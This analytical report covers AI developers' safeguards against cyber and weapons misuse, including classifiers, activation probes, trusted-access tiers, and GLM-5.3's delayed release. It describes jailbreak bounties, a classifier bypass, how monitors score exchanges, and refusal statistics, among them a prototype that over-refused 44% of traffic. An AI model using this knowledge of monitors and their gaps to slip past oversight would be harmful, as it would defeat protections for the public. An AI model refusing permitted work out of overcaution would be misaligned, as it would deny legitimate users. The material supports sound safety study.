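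OpenAI has long since replaced these models, but the basic arrangement of usage rules, a filter, trained refusals and monitoring was in place by March 2023.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic next built much stronger filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs reliable, detailed answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of limited use.

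The system has two classifiers, both language models retrained for the job. One reads the user's whole prompt before the main model answers. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after every token estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. The user keeps whatever text has already appeared, so the classifier has to react early.

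To train the classifiers, Anthropic first wrote a constitution, a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote thousands of requests and answers of each kind, and other programs translated, reworded and disguised them. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

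Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, they submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype was far too strict to use, because it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

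Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Harmless questions about chemistry were refused more often than harmless questions on other topics. The people who had attacked the prototype did not attack this version, so the evidence that it can withstand determined humans is weaker than the automated test results suggest.

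*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to its original Constitutional Classifiers. Further testing had shown that the first system could miss harm when it judged an answer without seeing the request. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The new classifier was harder to defeat but needed 50% more compute.

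They cut the cost by checking in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model has to compute anyway. For each token the probe works out

z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. A higher z means that the exchange looks more harmful. The system averages z over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word in a harmless answer is unlikely to set it off. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

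If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier built from Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the classifier can move a suspicious exchange back towards a harmless rating. Because the first stage only passes exchanges on, it can be set to flag them on weak evidence. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

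| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly costs much less. Its refusal rate fell by less than it first appears, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, while their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. The improvement in security is hard to measure because so few attacks succeeded. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks. The attackers found one, which is encouraging, but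 luck could account for part of the difference.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Stricter CBRN protections from May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, switched on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its safety policy reserves this level for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule it out.

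Constitutional classifiers then began checking live traffic for a narrow set of weapons topics. Anthropic could exempt vetted customers whose legitimate work touched on those topics, and it offered bounties for jailbreaks. The same level required stronger defences against theft of the weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These controls also protect the other safeguards, because a thief with the weights could run the model without any classifier.

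### How developers extended the safeguards to hacking

OpenAI was the first of the two to make a cyber-capable model generally available with stricter rules for unverified users. It introduced its first cyber-specific safeguards in 2025 and its first cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI's own framework prohibits it from releasing a model with that rating until it has safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

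OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how the company trained its model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and ran classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity. It gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. Users who want to do risky but legitimate work can verify their identity to face fewer blocks. OpenAI still forbids verified users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. When traffic is flagged, OpenAI switches the user to the less capable GPT-5.2 rather than refusing, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026).

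In April OpenAI began to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that has extra training in security work and refuses fewer requests. It can analyse compiled software, so a defender can check a program for malware without its source code. OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers whose data it could not keep, because it could see less of what they were doing. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders of critical infrastructure. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the same basic idea as Anthropic's probe.

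GPT-5.4-Cyber has different weights from the public model because OpenAI retrained it to refuse less. Anthropic later gave its trusted users the same weights as everyone else and turned off some of the classifiers for them. Access of this kind is quicker to grant and revoke, but the developer must control the machines the model runs on.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely within the year. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to stop attackers from using these skills while leaving the model's other abilities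 open to everyone, so it limited access to users it chose.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test compiled programs and try to break into their own systems. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on.

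By then Anthropic had spent several weeks using the model to search widely used software, and had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, without human guidance, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers and waited until they were fixed before describing them. For many others it published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which kept the flaw secret but would let Anthropic prove later that it had known about it.

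The partners faced fewer blocks than a member of the public would have. A digest of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, notes that probes monitored the partners' exchanges for misuse but did not block them. Anthropic's main safeguard for this model was therefore its choice of users, backed by monitoring. This approach suits a few dozen well-known organisations but leaves out nearly everyone else who writes or repairs software. Anthropic called the project a starting point. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and eventually to offer models of Mythos's ability to all its users.

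The trial came quickly. On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that scan requests in real time, as AppSec Santa (2026) reports.

### A public version of the same model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers covering hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to Glasswing's members with the cyber classifiers lifted.

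When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older, weaker model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic prefers this fallback to a refusal because most flagged users have an ordinary purpose and Opus can usually help them. It reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a fallback. The biology and chemistry classifiers previously covered a narrow set of weapons questions. Anthropic widened them for Fable 5 to cover most requests in both fields, because the model had become so good at real laboratory problems that the company no longer trusted the narrower coverage.

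According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cyber classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that barely works will tend to unlock a request in this margin, where it does little damage. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that the classifiers would block more legitimate work.

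Anthropic reported that bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many, and Linder and colleagues conclude that even a well-designed rule for single requests needs support from monitoring across requests.

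Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

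Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only the safety margin. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

### What the newest public models do

By late 2026 both companies gave the public a restricted version of their strongest models and let professionals apply for broader access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, in which one model has strong cyber and biology safeguards for the public and anyone who needs fewer safeguards can apply. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for the two preceding versions, adds that the classifiers check everything the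 model reads, including files and search results. Text that somebody other than the user wrote can therefore trigger a block. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback to another model themselves, or a blocked request stops.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI reserves this level for models that, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without constant human direction. At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code, but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more advanced work later.

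Anthropic reorganised its own trusted access in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
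| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

An individual must show government identification and may have to take a live photograph. A firm that wants to build exploits must supply evidence such as professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, and its staff need background checks. Some uses remain forbidden at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed decisions on the middle tier.

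Members of Project Glasswing move to the top tier. For other applicants, Anthropic also considers which country they operate in and whom they work for, and takes more care with those who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The public models still let anyone look for flaws in their own source code without approval. By default, participants in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data to check whether they keep to the terms.

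### What an open release can copy

An open-weight developer can copy the trained refusals in full, since they are part of the weights, but it is harder to say how much they achieve by themselves. Sharma and colleagues tested several versions of the model on a sample of the prompts people had used to attack their prototype. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14 per cent against one with trained refusals. Adding the classifier on requests cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the classifier on answers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

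Nearly all the protection against those prompts came from the part that a downloaded copy lacks. But paid attackers wrote the prompts to get past safeguards, often by making the question look innocent, and the model dates from 2024. Trained refusals would do much better against a plain request for a nerve agent, and developers have improved them since then.

Developers can also publish classifiers. The 2025 paper explains how to generate the training data from a written list, and a probe needs only activations, which anyone who runs the weights can read. A company that hosts an open model for customers could therefore add a probe with almost no extra computation. A private user has no reason to add one. Attackers can also practise on a published classifier without being observed. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their system to protect it.

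Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. It accounts for this difference much as CAISI does, by testing closed models through their developers' own services and running open models locally without classifiers.

Fallback to a weaker model doesn't work on a private copy, because the user already has the stronger model and nobody else controls which one responds. The developer could publish only a weaker model, but then legitimate users would lose the stronger one too. An open-weight developer also couldn't have done what Anthropic did in June, when it suspended the model and restored it with a new classifier.

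Trusted access can work for an open model only until its weights are published. In August, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and delayed the public release by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these guardrails temporary, in contrast to the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay gave the partners a head start on finding flaws, but after the release Z.ai could no longer choose who used the model.

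## Is cybersecurity a new reason for refusals?

Developers have trained models to refuse hacking requests since at least 2022, and researchers were already warning about AI-assisted hacking in 2018. The US government and OpenAI both wrote cyber thresholds before the end of 2023. Large developers began holding back whole models because of their hacking skill only in 2026. Anthropic did so in April with Mythos Preview, a closed model, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

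### How hacking joined the list of dangers

Researchers raised the concern years before ChatGPT. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered how people might misuse AI over the following five years. They noted that criminals could either tailor attacks to a few victims or use crude methods against thousands, and they expected AI to weaken this trade-off by doing the skilled work. Their examples included automated hacking and spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages written for a particular victim. Their summary discusses drones as a physical threat but does not mention chemical or biological weapons.

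Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess risks before publishing sensitive work, but didn't propose refusals. They also suggested that the field explore "central access", in which people use a system without receiving a copy, as they now do with closed models.

OpenAI looked at the danger again in July 2021, in its paper on Codex, an early model for writing code. It judged that Codex did not yet make malware materially easier to write, but stronger models would need further study. In December 2022, Anthropic used a request to hack a neighbour's wifi as an example in its paper on constitutional training.

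OpenAI described its cyber refusals in the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It had hired outside security experts to test the model, and they found it no better than existing tools for exploring a network or exploiting a flaw, partly because it invented facts and could read only a limited amount of code at once. It was more useful for drafting phishing emails if the user already knew something about the target. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring.

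These refusals were narrow. In one published example, GPT-4 is told that it is an expert penetration tester, someone paid to break into systems to check their security, and asked to list the vulnerabilities in some code. The released model lists five and explains how to fix most of them. OpenAI presents this as a dual-use skill rather than a failure of the safeguard.

Open models went through similar tests within months. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, after more than 350 people, including cybersecurity specialists, had tried to provoke harmful answers from it. Meta also tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported only marginal findings. The model's usage policy banned the creation of malware.

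Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama for programmers, in August. Its testers included specialists in malware and offensive security. They also looked for over-refusal and found a few cases, such as the model refusing a question about how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a program.

In December 2023 Meta published CyberSecEval, a set of tests in its Purple Llama collection of safety tools. The tests measured how often a model wrote insecure code and how often it complied with requests to help with a cyberattack. Seven models from Meta and OpenAI complied with a little over half of these requests on average, and models that were better at coding tended to comply more often. Refusing to help with cyberattacks was therefore an established aim for open models by the end of 2023, although the models often failed to meet it.

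### From a danger to a threshold

Unlike a list of dangers, a threshold commits a developer to a specified response when a model reaches a defined level of capability.

At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their future models for several dangers, including help with weapons and with finding and exploiting software flaws. The commitments recognized that hacking skills also have defensive uses and might be appropriate to include in a model, but made no such allowance for biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They did not require a company to withhold a model, whatever its tests found.

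President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, included hacking in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model." The definition depended partly on whether a model could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, and it gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control.

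The weapons example depends on who receives the help, while the cyber example depends on what the model can do by itself. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse. The order required developers to report on their most powerful models but not to make them refuse anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under the same order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied models with public weights. In its July 2024 report, it considered cyberattacks alongside CBRN weapons and asked how much danger open weights added beyond that of closed models and existing tools. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

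OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical for cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would release only models that scored medium or lower after accounting for safeguards. A model scored high for cybersecurity if, given tools, it could build valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. The first model OpenAI rated high for cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026.

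Anthropic was slower to set a cyber threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the October 2024 revision set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that could do AI research. The revision listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without specifying a level that would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it would consider tiered access and phased releases for models with advanced hacking skill, and it used both in 2026. When Anthropic first switched on its stronger protections, in May 2025, they covered CBRN weapons but not hacking.

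Meta, which regularly published model weights, adopted the idea in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The framework described cyber outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network. If a model would significantly help someone achieve such an outcome, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

Outside researchers were also asking for cyber-specific rules by then. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) proposed controls on specific dangerous skills, such as consistently building exploits for critical flaws, instead of on whole models. The evidence was modest. DeepSeek-R1 had answered more than 90 per cent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge, but a person can pass such a test without being able to break into anything.

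### Releases delayed before GLM-5.3

OpenAI withheld an open model for fear of misuse as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version. Its worries included phishing, as well as fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November. However, OpenAI was worried about convincing text, and GPT-2 had no useful ability to find or exploit software flaws.

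OpenAI also delayed gpt-oss. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because nobody could take the weights back after release. Altman did not single out hacking. OpenAI published the weights in August.

Delaying weights for safety was therefore not new in 2026. Z.ai's delay was unusual because the company gave hacking skill as the main reason.

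### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes the cyber results that led to the delay.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find a flaw in source code and confirm it | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: build exploits against hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
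| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: the same tasks with six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

In the model card, Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 scores as those of Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute them to Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3's lead in finding flaws amounts to about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Mythos 5 was clearly better at turning flaws into attacks, completing almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3 in six hours. But this was also the area where GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2, completing more than three times as many tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that its model was better at reviewing code and confirming flaws than at carrying out complete operations, according to KrASIA.

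GLM-5.3 starts from the same pretrained weights as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further post-training. Z.ai says in the card that as it scaled up this training, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It calls the skill emergent, researchers' term for abilities that appear without a developer aiming for them.

That is only partly accurate, because Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a more convincing explanation, that Z.ai meant to make the model better at finding flaws but did not expect it to improve so much at exploiting them. The two skills overlap heavily, since understanding why a program fails is much of what a model needs to exploit it. KrASIA reports that Z.ai also trained the model on engineering jobs designed to resemble several days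 of a senior programmer's work.

Z.ai gave chosen partners early access and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards it was strengthening had to distinguish crime from fixing bugs, teaching security and authorised testing. The company was delaying the downloadable weights, but the model was available in other ways before they came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and a programming interface among them.

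Z.ai also argued that openness would help defenders. It objected to a few closed providers controlling the best defensive tools, and said that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have them too. It announced an Open Source Shield programme to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to the model. Axios reports that Z.ai also opened a website disclosing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

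Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI compared the plan to Project Glasswing, but with openness as an asset. The comparison is fair for the first two weeks, but after that attackers could download the same model as the defenders. Z.ai acknowledged in its post that it could not control how people would change or use the model.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an unusual condition in the licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over how the largest cloud companies host the model, but it doesn't restrain a criminal with a private copy, who would be unlikely to respect a licence.

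Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai would need to show how the model behaved before and after the extra training, or which flaws its partners fixed in the meantime. Such a delay also advertises a model's skill, so safety may not have been Z.ai's only motive. If it hoped to impress investors, it failed at first. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day of the announcement.

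On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models that can hack nearly as well as the best available would probably make attacks considerably worse. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. As of 6 October, however, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert could find no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

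Lambert's observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence than it might seem. Five or six weeks is a short time for attackers to plan an attack and for others to discover it, investigate it and publish the results. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used. De Gregorio lists this as a particular problem with open weights.

### How the case for cyber refusals differs from the case for weapons refusals

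The argument for refusing to help with CBRN weapons is fairly simple. The possible harm is enormous, and hardly anyone needs the detailed instructions. Developers often put hacking in the same category, but the argument for refusing to help with it differs in at least five ways.

A developer can refuse to give a nerve agent recipe without turning away many legitimate users, but it has to decide which exploit requests to allow, because many come from people whose job is to prevent attacks. Cybersecurity differs less from general biology and chemistry, where the wider classifiers on Fable 5 also deny ordinary scientists some access to the model.

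**Help for defenders.** A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can fix it before an attacker uses it. The defender often needs the same output that helps the attacker, a clear account of what is wrong and how to trigger it. Knowledge of pathogens also helps biological defence, but a recipe for making a pathogen does not provide a vaccine, and developing and distributing vaccines takes much longer than fixing most programs.

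Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally, though. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while defenders have to check each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. A list of 2,400 flaws is valuable to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, but it also gives them a great deal of work.

Security researchers have long defended publishing the flaws they find by arguing that software can be fixed and that one fix can protect millions of machines. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warned against applying this argument to AI in general and concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security. The argument works better for a model that finds software flaws than for one that writes propaganda, because somebody can patch the flaws, though patching one doesn't stop the model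 from finding others.

Some damage from a cyberattack is also permanent. A company can restore its files from backups, but it can't make stolen medical records private again. An attack that disables a hospital or a power grid can kill people. Still, people can recover from most cyberattacks, and a successful biological attack could kill far more people than almost any cyberattack could.

An exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch, but instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous. Chemists in Germany discovered sarin in 1938, and it is still lethal. Even a temporary delay in publishing a model can therefore be useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues give this reason for Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, a model the company expected other developers to match.

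Two weeks is a short head start. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a problem before publishing the details. Even after developers write a fix, attackers can use the flaw until the fix reaches users, and GLM-5.3 has built working Firefox exploits in that interval. The ability to find flaws also outlasts any particular exploit, so a model can remain dangerous after developers have fixed everything it found in its first month.

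A weapon maker needs more than information. The GPT-4 system card also lists materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences make hard to obtain. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could save some hours of weapons research, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to produce a weapon. A refusal is therefore one of several obstacles to making one.

An exploit is already a working tool, and an AI agent can sometimes run the attack as well. The main physical requirement is a computer. Cornelißen gives GLM-5.3's full size as about 1,500 gigabytes, although compressed versions are as small as 217. A 467-gigabyte version would just fit on a Mac costing a little over €10,000, and an attacker could also rent a server. Cornelißen argues that anyone able to run the model could have paid $20 for a closed one, so the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines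 suggest. But the provider of a closed model can block the work or close the account.

The main argument for stricter refusals in cybersecurity than in weapons is that hacking lacks physical obstacles. If a model refuses to build an exploit, an unskilled attacker may have no other way to get one. In most other respects, the case for refusing is weaker for hacking, because refusals affect more legitimate users, defenders lose more, and the potential loss of life is usually smaller. A developer that applies its weapons rules to cybersecurity will probably refuse too many requests, but treating exploits as ordinary programming will help some criminals who could not have managed alone.

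### Is the motive new, or only more important?

The record does not support the claim that cybersecurity is a new reason for refusals. In July 2023, three years before Z.ai's announcement, Meta tested whether an open model would help with cyber weapons. By then or soon afterwards, governments and developers had also written most of the relevant arguments into policy, including the argument that the skills used in attacks also help defenders.

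The argument for refusing cybersecurity requests has changed much less than the models' ability to carry them out. GPT-4 was poor at building exploits, so its cyber refusals prevented little harm and did little to hinder security workers. When a model like GLM-5.3 refuses, it withholds work that an unskilled attacker could use and that would take a professional days to produce. OpenAI set its "high" threshold for cyber capability when its models were well below it, and began to apply the stricter rules when a model reached it.

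One newer development is that developers block a wider range of requests. In 2023, GPT-4 answered a request to list vulnerabilities, while Fable 5's classifiers block some such requests. Developers have moved from refusing people who reveal a bad purpose to restricting the skill itself for anyone they have not vetted.

The other is the connection between hacking and ordinary programming, which GLM-5.3 made clear. A developer can remove detailed virology from its training data and still sell an excellent coding assistant. Z.ai set out to build a model that was better at programming, and the result was also much better at hacking, which Z.ai had only partly intended. The same may happen to other developers that train models on long software tasks, including some that publish their weights and have never planned for cyber risk. In October, Moonshot decided to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi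 K3.1 Pro before publishing it, which suggests that at least one other Chinese developer now sees cyber skill as something to check before release.

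## How reliably do open models refuse as released?

Open models usually refuse a user who states a harmful purpose. They refuse much less often when the user asks for similar work and gives an innocent reason or no reason. That weakness matters most in hacking, where security staff and criminals want the same code. Refusal rates differ so much between developers and between tests that no single figure describes open models as a group.

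Researchers used to measure refusals mainly with plain harmful requests. HarmBench, a well-known test of this kind, covers 400 harmful behaviours, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier judges whether each reply is safe. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists results for 81 models, all from asking for each behaviour directly. It marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores near the top are too close together to tell good models apart. Newer tests give models long tasks that involve software tools, vary the reason given for a request, or leave the reason out.

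### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI used both kinds of test on GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It began with 30 private requests for help with offensive hacking, such as planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotaging systems and evading common defences. Because much security work is dual-use, CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It used grading models to check whether each reply complied in full. CAISI also repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model it tested.

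GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also counted the relevant terms in each reply, because a jailbroken model may answer without saying anything useful. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's replies less informative. CAISI judged the model moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models it compared.

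CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten of ExploitBench's Chrome tasks, each supplying the flawed software and the patch that repairs it. The model worked as an agent, running tools and reading the results for up to 300 messages. CAISI counted the messages before the model refused to continue or the service blocked it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and all ten concerned the same browser engine. A model that refused 26 per cent of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore rules out a safeguard that usually stops this kind of exploit work, but not one that occasionally does.

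SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Anthropic introduced real-time cyber classifiers with Opus 4.7, so some of those refusals may have come from the classifiers and not from the model.

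### Stated intent and the work itself

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests, which stated a criminal or unauthorised aim. It refused none of CAISI's ten tasks, which also involved building exploits but were described as technical jobs, with no victim and no sign that the user meant harm. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence unless the request is openly malicious. GLM-5.2's refusals apparently depend more on users' stated intentions than on what they ask it to build.

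The two tests also differed in format. Each of the 30 requests was a single message, while the exploit tasks were long and involved using tools. Some models refuse less often in long tasks with tools, whatever the purpose, so format may explain part of the gap. To separate the effects of format and purpose, CAISI would have had to give GLM-5.2 the same exploit tasks with a stated criminal purpose.

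Whether the lack of refusals was a failure depends on the policy the model should follow. A developer might reasonably let a model help with exploits for flaws that already have a patch. Z.ai published neither a safety framework for GLM-5.2 nor results from safeguard tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it meant to permit exploit work.

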